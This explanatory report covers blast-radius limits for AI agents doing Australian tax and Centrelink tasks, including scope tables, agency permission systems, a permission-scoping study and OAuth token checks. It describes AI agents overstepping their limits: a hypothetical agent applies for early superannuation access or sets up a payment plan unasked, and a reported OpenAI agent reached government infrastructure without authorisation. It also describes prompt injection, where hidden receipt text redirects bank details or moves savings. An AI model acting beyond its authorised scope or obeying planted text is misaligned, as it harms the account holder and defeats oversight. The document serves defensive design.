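# Blast-radius limits for AI agents in tax and benefits services: how scoping confines an agent to its assigned task

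## The tax-return agent and the accounts it could reach

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools and services. While a chatbot can explain a tax deduction, an agent can open the return, enter the deduction and submit the form. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of AI safety research priorities, identifies this ability to act as what separates agents from earlier generative AI. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could cause with the access it has, if it errs or if somebody manipulates it. A blast-radius limit gives the agent only the access its assigned task needs and blocks everything else at a point that the AI model does not control.

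In Australia, a single sign-in can reach a person's tax return, retirement savings, debts and benefits. Someone who wants help only with the return has no official way to limit an agent to it. Officials from the two agencies concerned said in September 2026 that the identity systems for citizens' agents did not yet exist, according to Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026). A properly limited agent for lodging returns therefore exists only as a design, but nothing stops a person from giving a general-purpose agent her own sign-in, which risks exposing everything else that sign-in can reach.

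### One taxpayer and three institutions

A hypothetical taxpayer asks an agent to lodge her income tax return. She is due a refund of A$2,500. She also has A$150,000 in superannuation, Australia's compulsory retirement savings. Funds hold these savings, but people partly manage them through the tax office. She owes A$8,000 in tax from earlier years, has a student loan, and receives a payment called Family Tax Benefit.

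The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) handles the return, the refund and the tax debt, and its online services also show her student loan. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink payments and Medicare, pays the family benefit. Her superannuation fund, which is separate from both agencies, holds the A$150,000. If she requests a transfer to another fund on the ATO's website, the ATO notifies the old fund, which generally takes three days to move the money, according to the ATO's *Transferring or consolidating your super*.

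According to the ATO's *Payment plans*, the ATO puts refunds towards any tax debt, even when the taxpayer already has a payment plan. Even a flawless return would probably bring her no cash, because the A$2,500 refund would go towards her A$8,000 debt and leave her owing A$5,500 plus interest. Her superannuation is sixty times the size of the refund. The agent's task involves the smallest sum she has at stake, so an agent that went beyond it would be acting on larger ones.

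### What the sign-in opens

People can reach nearly all of this through myGov, an online account that Services Australia runs. Services Australia's *About myGov* lists twenty services that one account can link to, including the ATO, Centrelink, Child Support, Medicare, the National Disability Insurance Scheme and My Health Record. Each person chooses which to link. Suppose the taxpayer has linked the ATO and Centrelink, which she would need to do to manage her tax and her family payment online.

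Signing in starts a session, during which a service treats every request as coming from the account holder. The ATO side of her session covers far more than the annual return. She can lodge and amend returns, ask for a payment plan, lodge an objection, and fill in employment forms, including the one for telling an employer which superannuation fund to pay. She can also change her address, phone number and bank account details in ATO online services. Under the "Super" menu, she can choose a new fund or transfer her savings, as myGov's *Managing your super* describes.

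| What she has | Who deals with it | What a signed-in person can do online |
|---|---|---|
| Tax return and A$2,500 refund | ATO | Lodge, amend and track the return; change bank account details |
| A$8,000 tax debt | ATO | Make payments; set up, adjust or cancel a payment plan |
| A$150,000 in superannuation | Her fund, with requests through the ATO | Check balances; choose a new fund; request a transfer |
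| Student loan | ATO | View the loan account |
| Family payment | Services Australia | See and repay any Centrelink debt; set up or edit repayments |

The transfer in the superannuation row would move her savings from one complying fund to another rather than pay them out, and they would stay locked away until she met a condition of release, usually retirement. A mistaken transfer could still harm her. An online transfer always takes the whole balance and closes the old account, so she could lose the life insurance attached to it or pay higher fees for decades. Undoing the mistake could be slow, because a second transfer within 12 months may not be possible. If she has registered her phone through the ATO app, she must verify the transfer in the app before the request goes in, so an agent with access to her browser session but not her phone could not submit it. Without a registered device,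 she would not have that check.

### Two meanings of debt recovery

Telling an agent to stay away from "debt recovery" leaves something open, because both the debtor and the agency take actions under that name.

The taxpayer could ask the ATO for a payment plan for her A$8,000 debt, and may be able to do so online because she owes no more than A$200,000. She would then pay an agreed sum every week, fortnight or month while interest compounds daily on the remainder. If she fails to keep up with the plan or her other tax obligations, the plan can default, making the full overdue balance due at once. For Centrelink debts, Services Australia's *Money you owe* (2026) lets a person repay by card, Bpay or direct debit, and set up or edit a repayment arrangement. An agent with unrestricted access to these services could commit her to instalments she cannot afford, or cancel a plan she depends on.

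Raising and recovering debts is the job of Services Australia's officials and their systems. Raising a debt means establishing that the agency has paid someone too much and wants the money back. The agency can then recover the debt from later family payments or from a tax refund. *How we recover debts at tax time* describes both methods. When the agency balances family payments each year, it deducts old debts from any top-up before paying it out. In a "tax refund garnishee", it takes the refund of someone who gets no payment from it and has made no arrangement to repay. People with family payment debts have less protection because, under the wording in Services Australia's *How we recover Centrelink debts at tax time* (2026), the agency may take their refunds even if they have a repayment arrangement.

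An agent working from her myGov account could not raise a debt or garnish a refund, because the account has no function for either. It could contribute only by supplying figures that the agency later uses. Limits on the agent can therefore completely block its access to payment plans and direct debits, but they cannot stop the agency from raising a debt or garnishing a refund itself, which an incorrect return might lead it to do.

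### Scope and least privilege

The limit is a scope, which is the set of actions an agent is authorized to take, on which records, with which values and for how long. For this taxpayer, a sensible scope might let the agent read her income records, prepare one return for one income year and lodge it before a certain date. It would not let the agent transfer her superannuation, set up a payment plan or change the bank account that receives her refunds, even though the same sign-in gives access to all of these.

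The usual rule for how wide a scope should be is the principle of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access its task needs. Computer security has used the principle for decades, mostly by setting permissions once and leaving them alone. Bengio and colleagues want a stricter standard for agents, in which the scope fits the current task, changes as the task progresses, and expands only with explicit authorization. On this view, once the taxpayer's agent has lodged her return, it should lose the ability to lodge anything, and it should have to ask for permission if it later needs to amend the return.

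The principle of least privilege has wide support. Bengio and colleagues find it in guidance from Singapore, the United States and China. They base their list of agent hazards partly on advice from national cybersecurity agencies, including those of the Five Eyes intelligence partners. However, they note that least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation, and they call their findings on agents exploratory.

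Scope and least privilege together determine an agent's blast radius. If the taxpayer's agent has access to her whole session, it could affect her superannuation, payment arrangements and contact details as well as her return. A narrow scope limits the damage to what a bad return can do, which is still considerable.

The ATO also uses the term "Blast Radius" for a tool, unrelated to limiting agents, that traces how far a fraud has spread. Fish (2026), in *Second Commissioner Kirsten Fish's speech at the CPA Tax Forum 2026*, said it analyses networks of people, businesses and accounts for signs of fraud. She credited it with helping to protect 12,830 taxpayers between February 2025 and February 2026.

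### How the damage could start

The most obvious cause is error. Fish warned the same audience that generative AI can give confident-sounding but wrong answers. In June, ATO assistant commissioner Anita Challen said in Information Age's *Don't trust AI or 'finfluencers' this tax time, ATO says* (2026) that AI tools may draw on outdated material or other countries' tax law. An agent that acts can turn such a mistake into a transaction. For example, an agent asked to check whether a taxpayer has more than one superannuation account might misread the page and submit a request to combine them.

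An outsider can also cause the damage on purpose through prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The taxpayer's agent has to read many documents she did not write, such as receipts, invoices and emails from shops. A PDF receipt for work boots could include a line in white type on a white background telling the agent to replace her bank details with another account number. She would not see the line, but the agent would read it and could treat it as an order. In the ATO's audits of work-related expenses, the supporting evidence averages 147 pages, according to Fish. Most people will never face an audit, but an agent that gathers evidence for deductions will read the same sort of documents, and any of them could contain planted text.

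The remaining cause is that an agent can pursue the goal it was given by means its user did not want, even when it has the facts right and no attacker is involved. Suppose the taxpayer writes, "Lodge my return and get the refund into my bank account." The agent correctly works out that the ATO will keep the refund because of the A$8,000 debt, so it applies for early access to her superannuation to pay the debt off. The application might well fail. The step makes sense given the agent's instructions, but she would be appalled by it. Bengio and colleagues list a closely related hazard, in which agents acquire or use capabilities beyond what the task requires.

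In *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, an opinion article from November 2026, McMullen recounts that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access in June to infrastructure behind one of Services Australia's statistics portals. The agency learned of it in September, when OpenAI told it. The agent was not acting for a citizen or accessing a tax account, and the reported facts do not establish what caused the incident. The three-month gap is worrying for anyone who hopes to notice a straying agent and step in.

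Developers can address each cause separately, for example with better models to reduce errors or filters to catch planted text. A scope that excludes superannuation transfers blocks them whether the request came from a misread page, a receipt containing planted text or an overzealous plan. A scope doesn't prevent harm from the actions a task requires, so an agent that has to enter deductions can still enter a false one.

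### What the agencies said in September 2026

Mark Sawade, the ATO's chief information officer, and Jonathon Thorpe, deputy chief executive of Services Australia, said at a Gartner technology conference on the Gold Coast on 14 September 2026 that they expected citizens to use AI agents to deal with government. Sawade imagined people in mid-July asking a personal agent to fill out their income tax return, which would then deal with one or more of the government's own agents. Thorpe thought an individual's agent could do "a fairly good job" of using personal information to find the right services.

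Thorpe said the first problem is proving who someone is, and that "we don't have the plumbing necessary for agentic identity", particularly for consumers and citizens. He expected a solution eventually, but not soon. Sawade called identity one of the key things to solve and said government services were "a long way" from embracing individuals' agents, according to Information Age. Thorpe thought AI would be easier to use inside his own agency, supporting staff instead of dealing with the public itself.

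When the taxpayer signs in to myGov, the ATO knows that the session is hers. If an agent uses that session, the ATO cannot reliably tell the agent's requests from her own, so it has no basis for allowing her to transfer superannuation while refusing the agent. If the agent had its own identity, the ATO could give it narrower access than hers. McMullen argues that the agent also needs authority with stated limits and an end date, which the taxpayer can revoke. McMullen runs an identity company and has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction between identity and authority is sound, because the ATO could know whose agent is making a request without knowing what she has allowed it to do.

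No official statement on citizens' agents appears to have followed by early December. The main identity news was that, from 1 December, private companies could apply to verify customers through the government's Digital ID system, and accredited private identity providers could apply to join it, according to Biometric Update's *Australia opens myID to business, brings private providers into govt system*. The system includes myID, an app people use to establish a reusable digital identity, which is separate from their myGov account. Verifying a customer's identity is different from verifying that software is acting for her within limits she has set.

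Thorpe also worried about liability. He asked, but did not answer, what the government's responsibility would be if someone set up an agent without quite the right guardrails. The ATO already has an answer for the contents of a return. Challen said in June that taxpayers remain accountable for the accuracy of what they or their agents provide, even if they used AI tools to prepare it, and Fish repeated in August that taxpayers remain responsible for their information. So if the agent invents a deduction, the taxpayer is responsible. But those statements cover information, not actions such as a superannuation transfer she never asked for. They leave open whether the taxpayer, the agent's developer, the fund or the agency that accepted the request should bear the loss of her life insurance in that case.

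## Deciding what the agent may do

An accountant asked to "lodge my tax return" knows roughly what the job includes, but a program that has to hold an agent to that request has much less to go on. The request doesn't specify an income year, so it could cover an overdue return from 2019 as easily as the latest one. It also doesn't specify whether the agent may claim a deduction without a receipt or send in a correction months later. Before anyone can enforce a limit, somebody has to turn the request into entries specific enough to compare with each action the agent attempts.

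### The parts of a scope

It is easiest to start with the steps of the job. The taxpayer's agent reads the income details the ATO already holds, reads her receipts, fills in a draft, shows it to her and lodges it. Later it checks whether the ATO has processed the return. The scope specifies an action and a record for each step. Most steps also need some combination of permitted values, a limit on the number of uses, an expiry date and the taxpayer's approval.

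The action is a single operation, such as reading, preparing or lodging. Preparing and lodging need separate entries because a mistake in a draft does no harm until somebody lodges it. The record is what the agent may act on, in this case her own return for the 2026–27 income year. If the scope left out the year, the agent could lodge returns for years she never mentioned.

Permitted values restrict what the agent can enter once it has the right form open. The scope might require the taxpayer's wages to match the figure her employer reported, or cap her deductions at an amount she chooses. Without such limits, an agent told to "prepare the 2026–27 return" could claim A$40,000 for work boots. The limits are easy to forget because that instruction sounds precise.

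A limit on uses lets the agent lodge only one return. An expiry date covers jobs that are never finished, so a permission granted in July and then forgotten no longer works the following May. Both limits can differ from step to step. The agent may need to save a draft twenty times but lodge only once, and it has no reason to check on the return's progress until it has lodged it.

The agent should get the taxpayer's approval before some steps, especially those that are hard to undo or that leave her legally responsible for the result. She needs to see her total income, each deduction, the expected refund or bill, and the account that would receive any money, because her approval means little if the agent only asks whether to continue. Her approval should cover only the figures she saw. If the agent later changes a deduction, whether by mistake or because of planted text in a receipt, it should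 have to ask again.

Everything the scope leaves out is off limits. If the scope instead listed only forbidden actions, the agent could use any function that the ATO later added to its website or that the list's author forgot. Software can carry many of the scope's entries in an access token, a digital credential sent with each request, but a person has to decide on them first.

### The scope for the tax return

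For this taxpayer, the full scope might look as follows. The dates and the A$2,000 limit are hypothetical choices of hers.

| Status | Action | Record | Permitted values | Uses and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Read income details | Her ATO record for 2026–27 | Read only | Any number, until lodgment or 31 October 2027 |
| Allowed | Read receipts | One folder that she selects | Read only | Any number, until lodgment or 31 October 2027 |
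| Allowed | Prepare and save a draft | Her 2026–27 return | Income as reported to the ATO; deductions with receipts, up to A$2,000 in total; refund account already on file | Any number, until lodgment or 31 October 2027 |
| Allowed | Check progress | Her 2026–27 return | Read only | Any number, for 60 days after lodgment |
| Approval needed | Change an income figure that the ATO filled in | The draft | Only the new figure she has seen | Once per approval |
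| Approval needed | Claim a deduction without a receipt, or go over A$2,000 | The draft | Only the amount she has seen | Once per approval |
| Approval needed | Lodge the return | Her 2026–27 return | Exactly the figures she has seen | Once, by 31 October 2027 |
| Barred | Amend the return after lodgment, or lodge for another year | Any return | None | None |
| Barred | Transfer superannuation, choose a fund or apply for early access | Any fund | None | None |
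| Barred | Set up, change or cancel a payment plan or direct debit | Any debt | None | None |
| Barred | Change bank, address or contact details | Her ATO profile | None | None |
| Barred | Do anything in Centrelink, Medicare or another linked service | All records | None | None |
| Barred | Appoint a representative, change sign-in settings or widen this scope | Her accounts | None | None |

The barred rows let the taxpayer quickly check that her savings are out of reach, and they help whoever has to implement the scope using a real system's permissions. They add no restrictions, because the agent can do only what the scope allows. The draft row fixes the refund account because the return has its own field for it, separate from the bank details that a later row bars the agent from changing.

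The rule in the last row stops the agent from expanding its own powers. Services Australia already applies a similar rule to human helpers. According to its *Self service for nominees*, a person who manages a customer's Centrelink account online cannot use the account to add or remove a representative, or to change the customer's password or secret questions.

### An agent that only reports income

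A benefits agent can have a much shorter scope. Suppose a man who receives JobSeeker Payment and works shifts in a café wants an agent only to report his pay to Centrelink for each reporting period. The taxpayer would have no use for this agent, because Centrelink takes regular income reports from people on income support payments, and Family Tax Benefit is not one of those payments.

Centrelink fills in much of the form in advance, using pay data that employers send through Single Touch Payroll, the national payroll reporting system. Services Australia instructs customers to check, confirm or change those figures and add any missing employment income. Some job seekers also answer questions about whether they have met their obligations, such as whether they worked at least 30 hours in the period.

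| Status | Action | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Read the pay data and his payslips; enter missing pay in a draft report | Current reporting period only; amounts must match a payslip |
| Approval needed | Change a figure that Centrelink filled in; answer questions about his obligations; submit the report | One report per period, from the reporting date until 13 days later; the whole scope ends after three months |
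| Barred | Everything else in his account, including claims, advance payments, debts, personal details and where his payments go | None |

He should approve each report before the agent submits it because mistakes are awkward to fix. Once he has confirmed payroll income, he has to contact the agency and provide evidence to change it. The dates follow the agency's practice. Services Australia does not accept online reports before the reporting date and, in some cases, refuses them more than 13 days after it. Unlike the tax return, this job repeats, so the limit on uses has to reset each reporting period.

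### What human representatives may do

Agencies have long had to decide how much of a person's affairs a human helper may handle. Their rules show which parts of these scopes existing systems could already express.

Tax practices use Access Manager, the ATO's permission system, to control what each employee or piece of connected software may do. The ATO's *Registered agent online services guide* lists four permission levels for activity statements, on which businesses report several taxes. View lets a user see past statements, Prepare lets them save a draft, Lodge lets them submit an original statement, and Revise lets them amend one. For an individual's income tax return, the guide lists only Prepare and Lodge, and both are done through software.

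A practice could use those two permissions to let an AI agent draft returns but leave lodging them to a human. The absence of a Revise permission makes amendments harder to control. The ATO states that Lodge covers both original and amended versions of one annual business report, but it does not make clear whether the same is true of individual returns. A practice reading the guide could not rule out that software with permission to lodge a return could also amend it later.

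Permissions for superannuation are better separated. Staff need a separate permission even to view a client's superannuation accounts, and the guide lists no permission for moving a client's savings to another fund. An AI agent using the taxpayer's own sign-in would apparently have more control over her A$150,000 than a registered tax agent's staff have.

The ATO lists no income year, dollar limit, number of uses or end date for any of these Access Manager permissions. It designed Access Manager for businesses and registered agents, so an individual who lodges her own return cannot use it to limit what a helper can do.

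The limits on staff apply within a wider authority that the client gives the practice. Since November 2023, businesses other than sole traders have had to start giving that authority themselves, by nominating a tax agent through their own secure account (The Tax Institute, 2024). The ATO brought in the requirement because criminals were stealing tax agents' identities and adding other agents' clients to their lists. A tax agent can help a client through the nomination but cannot complete it. Likewise, an AI agent should be able to help set its own scope but not finalise it. Once a tax agent links to the client's income tax account, it gets access to all the client's tax accounts. The agent must take up the nomination within 28 days, but that deadline does not limit how long the access lasts.

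Centrelink sorts helpers by type. Services Australia's *Authorising a person or organisation to enquire or act on your behalf* (2024), a form for customers whose helper is overseas, has four options:

- A person permitted to enquire can only ask questions about payments and services.
- A person permitted to update can also change details of income, assets and personal information.
- A correspondence nominee can do most Centrelink business, including completing and signing forms.
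- A payment nominee receives the customer's money and must spend it for the customer's benefit.

None of these fits the man at the café. A payment nominee cannot report his income online. A correspondence nominee can, but may also apply for advance payments, claim many benefits, change his address and repay his debts. A person permitted to update is a closer fit, but still has authority over his personal information. He could ask for narrower authority, but the Services Australia form makes him responsible for telling the helper about any limits. For an AI agent, those limits would only be a line in its instructions, which planted text could cause it to ignore. Staff who doubt the helper's authority take no action until the customer clarifies it, but this safeguard works only if someone has a doubt.

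Centrelink's rules set stronger limits on which records a helper can reach and for how long. A Centrelink nominee cannot deal with Medicare or Child Support for the same person without separate authorisation, according to Services Australia's *Authorised representatives and nominees*. That boundary disappears if the helper uses the customer's myGov sign-in. Services Australia also accepts spoken authority for one occasion only, which in effect limits the number of uses. The overseas form lets the customer choose an end date but also offers "indefinitely". myGov's *Become a Centrelink nominee* describes an arrangement that lasts until one side cancels it.

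HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, divides the work more clearly. Under its Making Tax Digital for Income Tax system, sole traders and landlords send quarterly figures as well as a return. *Choose agents for Making Tax Digital for Income Tax* describes two kinds of representative. A supporting agent, such as a bookkeeper, can send the quarterly updates but cannot submit the return or see the tax calculation. A main agent can submit and amend the return and request a repayment. Neither can set up a Direct Debit or change how HMRC contacts the client, who keeps those powers.

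HMRC still divides access by type of agent rather than by job. When a client has several supporting agents, HMRC cannot restrict any of them to one business. If the client drives a taxi and lets a flat, the bookkeeper who does the taxi accounts can also see the rent.

Giving people broad permissions is tolerable partly because other things restrain them. According to Services Australia's *Someone to act on your behalf* (2026), payment nominees must keep records of what they spend and may get a fine if they do not produce them on request. An AI agent has no money or personal reputation to lose, so technical limits have to provide more of the restraint.

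### When one permission contains another

A scope can only be as specific as the permissions it is built from. Suppose a tax practice wants its software to set up a payment plan for the taxpayer's A$8,000 debt but not touch her bank details. ATO documents are inconsistent about whether Access Manager allows this.

In an older, undated list of permissions, the ATO notes that "Submit payment plan" includes adding or updating financial and payment details. An ATO table online in January 2026 has the same note beside payment arrangements. But the ATO's September 2026 guide lists one permission for creating and managing payment plans and another for updating a client's bank account details, with no note that either includes the other.

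The newest document therefore points to separate permissions, but the ATO does not explain whether it has split the old one or only dropped the note. The guide is also inconsistent about bank details. Its section on client profiles puts them under the permission that also covers addresses and email addresses, while its permission list puts them under the financial one. Permission names can also be misleading. The list puts submitting client forms under "Clients (View)", although most of those forms require further permissions. Anyone using this system to limit what software can do would have to test what each permission allows.

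If a single permission covers both setting up a payment plan and redirecting refunds, the practice must either refuse it, which leaves the software unable to set up the plan, or grant it and give the software a power that the scope was supposed to withhold. That power is also the more dangerous of the two, because an attacker gains little from putting the taxpayer on a payment plan and a good deal from redirecting her refunds. The risk remains however carefully the scope is written, unless something else checks the details of each request.

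Limits on values can make a bundle less harmful. Centrelink lets a correspondence nominee change where a customer's payments go, but only to an account the customer holds alone or jointly, and only if the customer has no payment nominee. A nominee therefore cannot divert the money to his own account unless the customer shares it. The rule would still allow a joint account with an estranged partner, but it blocks the stranger's account number in a doctored receipt.

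### Role, task or a model's reading of the task

The oldest method of choosing a scope is to give everyone in a job role the same permissions, as HMRC does. Roles are simple to manage, but each has to cover everything a person might do in the job. A scope written for one kind of task, such as the table for the tax return, can be much narrower, but somebody has to write one for every kind of task. A third method is to have an AI model predict the necessary permissions from the user's request, which would also work for requests that nobody anticipated.

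Noyan (2026) compared role limits with a model of this kind in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, a September preprint by one independent researcher. Noyan used 600 task descriptions for employees of an invented company with six departments. Each had a label listing the minimum permissions the task needed, out of 15 such as reading a database or emailing someone outside the company. He trained a small language model on 500 of the descriptions and tested it on the other 100.

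To measure the benefit, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. Four permissions have a weight of 3, eight have a weight of 2 and three have a weight of 1, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure of 31. If a method leaves the agent with permissions that add up to 5, it has removed 26 of the 31 points, or about 84%. Noyan averaged this percentage over the 100 test tasks.

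| Method | Severity-weighted exposure removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role limits only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Model only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and model together | 84.4% | 23% |

The model removed far more access than the role limits did, but it also broke far more tasks. The exposure figure alone doesn't show this trade-off, because it counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. Adding role limits to the model raised the score by 0.2 points only because they removed needed permissions from two more tasks.

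Noyan's figures also suggest that little unnecessary access is left to remove. With the model alone, the agent kept permissions with an average weight of 4.89, of which only 0.53 was surplus. The tasks needed the remaining 4.36, or about 14% of the total weight, so even a perfect scope could have removed only about 86%. Any improvement would have to come mainly from breaking fewer tasks.

Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a usable system should deprive fewer than 10% of tasks of a permission they needed and reach 90% on a measure of how many of its grants were correct. No setting met both conditions. A larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, came closer to the first, depriving 11% of tasks of a permission they needed. But it gave 42% of tasks at least one permission they did not need, while the small model did so for 23% at the settings Noyan used for the comparison.

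The permissions themselves were part of the problem. The permission to read a database accounted for 34% of the small model's surplus access by weight, because it covered both sensitive and harmless data. Noyan proposes splitting it, and the same remedy would apply to an ATO permission that covered both payment plans and bank details.

These results come from one invented company, with AI-written tasks and only 100 tests. The same six departments appear in the training and test sets, so the model may have learned patterns specific to them rather than a general skill. The baseline also makes every method look better than it should, because few organisations would give everyone all 15 permissions. The model still removed 78.3% of the exposure that role limits left.

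None of the 600 descriptions was an attack, and Noyan accepts that the model would grant too much access if somebody tampered with the description it reads. This is a reason to set the scope from the taxpayer's typed request before the agent opens any of her receipts. Instructions hidden in white text in a PDF could then still mislead the agent, but they could not widen its scope.

Noyan did not compare the model with scopes that people had written in advance for each kind of task, which look like the better choice for tax returns. Millions of people lodge returns that involve much the same steps, so the ATO could write one standard scope, test it thoroughly and let each person fill in the year and their own limits. A model that reads requests makes more sense for unusual jobs, or for picking a standard scope from a short list, where even a wrong choice would give the agent a scope that somebody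 had checked.

### What a scope that is too narrow costs

When an agent lacks a permission that its task needs, the task fails or the agent has to ask for more access. At the 23% rate in Noyan's combined test, a person who delegated ten jobs a year could expect two or three to stop this way. An unfiled tax return can cost her money, even though the missing permission does not expose her to an attacker.

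Human tax professionals already face limits of this kind. BAS agents, who are registered to handle business activity statements and related work, can lodge a statement for the charge that employers pay when they underpay superannuation. The Tax Ombudsman's *Online Services for Agents* (2026) found that these agents cannot see the related account, so they struggle to check what the client owes. The ATO considers its role-based limits an important safeguard and has been cautious about loosening them. The Tax Ombudsman recommended a small exception that would let BAS agents see this account without giving them the wider access of a tax agent.

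Whoever wrote those permissions seems to have forgotten that somebody has to check the result after lodgment. The same mistake would be easy to make with the taxpayer's scope. If it allowed the agent to lodge the return but not to check its progress, she might not learn for weeks that the ATO had a query.

Frequent approval requests can also make her less careful. If she had forty receipts and the scope required her to approve each deduction separately, she would have pressed the same button forty times before the agent asked to lodge the return, and she might press it again without reading the figures. The A$2,000 allowance in the table lets the agent enter small claims that have receipts without asking her, so she can concentrate on unusual claims and the final return. But a false claim below the limit gets no separate check.

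The taxpayer's AI agent should also keep the draft while it waits for her answer, and carry on from there once she gives it. This avoids a problem that human tax agents face when they start a payment plan online for a client owing more than A$200,000 and have to begin again by phone. The Ombudsman objected that the ATO's need to review a request affects how it assesses the request, and should not dictate how the tax agent submits it.

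The worst outcome is that she gives up on the scope. Neither Noyan nor the Ombudsman measured how often people respond to repeated refusals by granting everything, but the temptation is clear, because she already has a sign-in that works for every task and giving it to the agent would end the interruptions. It would also give the agent access to her A$150,000 in superannuation again. A slightly wider scope that she keeps may therefore protect her better than a perfect one that she abandons. An agent that hits a limit should ask only for the one action it lacks, on one record and for one use, and the approval screen should have no button that allows everything.

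## Checking each request against the scope

A scope limits an agent only if software checks each request against it. This scope check happens outside the AI model, before the service carries out the request. The ATO has no scope check for citizens' agents, so any example is hypothetical, but most of the parts already exist. There have been methods for giving phone apps and websites limited access to people's accounts for years, and a tax-return agent could use them with some additions.

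### From approval to access token

Most of these methods build on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application access to an account without giving it her password. If the ATO used OAuth for the taxpayer's agent, the process would run as follows:

1. The agent asks the ATO's authorization server, the system that grants access, for the permissions in her scope.
2. The authorization server has her sign in on its own page, shows her the scope and asks her to approve it. The agent never sees her password.
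3. The authorization server issues an access token to the agent.
4. The agent sends the token with every request to the service that handles tax returns.
5. That service checks the token and the request, then acts or refuses.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that the real decision comes in the last step, when the service that holds the taxpayer's records chooses whether to act. The token records what she agreed to. If the service accepted any genuine token without reading its limits, her scope would not restrict the agent.

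Real tokens use abbreviated field names and long identifiers. A simplified, invented token for her agent might look like this:

```
issued by:     ATO authorization server
taxpayer:      account 4471
agent:         return-helper-09
valid at:      ATO tax-return service
permissions:   read income details, 2026–27
               save draft return, 2026–27, deductions up to A$2,000
issued:        20 July 2027, 10:00
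expires:       20 July 2027, 10:15
holder's key:  7c1e-a9
token number:  58213
signature:     (added by the authorization server)
```

The token lists the taxpayer and the agent on separate lines, so the ATO can tell the agent's requests from hers and allow the agent to do less. The "valid at" line stops the agent from using the token at any other service. The two permissions come from her scope, and the key ties the token to her agent's software. The agent can read the token but cannot alter it. If it changed A$2,000 to A$40,000, the signature would no longer match and the service would reject the token.

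South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted. They would also let the agent's credentials describe what it can do. In one of their examples, a text-only agent signs in to a medical portal with basic credentials, and the portal gives it a video assessment that it cannot process. If the credentials had listed this limit, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video. A tax agent's credentials could likewise record that the agent cannot read scanned receipts.

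The invented token leaves out two permissions the agent will need. It does not let the agent lodge, because the taxpayer must first approve the finished figures. It also does not let the agent access her receipts, because the ATO does not control the folder where she keeps them. Whoever stores that folder would have to issue a separate token.

Ordinary OAuth tokens contain much less detail. Their scopes are usually short labels such as "files.read", and an ATO version might be "returns.write". In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) object that these labels leave out the task's purpose, the particular documents and the number of uses. An agent with "returns.write" could change her 2019 return as well as this year's.

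An extension called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) lets an application ask for structured permissions instead, with separate fields for details such as the action, the record and the amount. The invented token follows this approach. The extension supplies only a format, so the ATO would still have to define what "save draft return" covers and write the software that enforces the A$2,000 limit. The standards that connect agents to tools still lack this level of detail. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the scopes in the Model Context Protocol, one of the main standards, as coarse-grained.

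### Four requests

Suppose the agent sends the ATO four requests in one morning.

| Request | What the scope check finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read her 2026–27 income details | The token lists this action for this year | Allowed |
| Lodge her 2026–27 return | The first token does not list lodging; a second one, issued after she approves the figures, does | Refused at first, then allowed once |
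| Transfer her A$150,000 in superannuation | Neither token is valid at the superannuation service or lists a transfer | Refused |
| Set up a payment plan for her A$8,000 debt | Neither token lists payment plans | Refused |

For the first request, the service confirms that the signature is genuine, the token has not expired and the agent holds the matching key. It then looks for the requested action and year among the permissions. Everything matches, so it sends back her wages and bank interest.

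Lodging a return takes two attempts. The service rejects the first because the agent's token doesn't permit lodging, so the agent requests that permission from the authorization server. The authorization server fetches the saved draft and shows the taxpayer the figures for approval. It should display them itself, because an agent that had followed planted text could show her one set of figures and lodge another. When she approves, the authorization server calculates a short code from the draft's contents and issues a second token, which permits the agent to lodge one return whose contents produce the same code.

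If the agent then changes even one deduction, the code no longer matches and the service rejects the return. The one-use limit also guards against accidental repeats. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may repeat an action when it does not know whether the first attempt worked. If the connection drops just after the agent lodges the return, it may well try again, and the service can reply that it already has the return instead of accepting another.

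The superannuation request starts with a doctored receipt containing planted instructions to move the taxpayer's savings to another fund, and the agent follows them. The superannuation service rejects the request for two separate reasons: the token is not valid there, and it does not authorize a transfer. The service can make both checks without information about the receipt and without detecting an attack.

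The payment plan is a more sympathetic case. The agent has correctly worked out that her refund will not clear her debt, and it decides that instalments would help. She might agree, but she has not given it permission to set up a plan, so the service refuses. The refusal should state which permission is missing so that the agent can tell her, and she can then set up the plan herself or approve that one action.

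### Why the model cannot do the checking

The superannuation service compares each request with a token and never reads the receipt, so no wording in the receipt can change what the token lists. A typed instruction from the taxpayer, such as "Lodge my return, but don't touch my super or my debts," is less reliable. A well-trained model would usually comply, but it receives both her instruction and the planted line in the receipt as text and has to determine which to follow. An attacker can keep rewording the planted line until the model follows it.

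Surapani and colleagues accept that training can make models propose fewer unauthorized actions, and they would keep it as a first filter, but they give several reasons not to rely on it alone. A trained model follows a rule most of the time but not always, nobody can prove that it will resist every possible attack, and it leaves no record of a decision that an auditor could examine. Training also rewards a model for meeting a measurable goal, which may differ from what its user has authorized. To support this last point, they cite research on systems that score well by defeating the purpose of the score. A tax agent trained to finish tasks might treat a missing permission as an obstacle to work around.

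An instruction in a prompt also never reaches the service, so the service can't enforce it. South and colleagues give the example of an agent that books flights. The user could put her credit card number in the prompt and tell the agent to stay within a budget, but she would then depend entirely on the agent's reliability. If the booking service instead stored the card and enforced a spending limit, a purchase over the limit would fail even if the agent ignored the budget.

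Instructions are still worth giving, because an agent told that it may not transfer superannuation will waste less time trying, and the taxpayer will see fewer requests for approval. But it is a mistake to count an instruction as a limit. Microsoft, which sells widely used access-management software, lists this mistake among the common pitfalls in its guidance on agents, along with broad roles that a team grants to get a trial running and never narrows.

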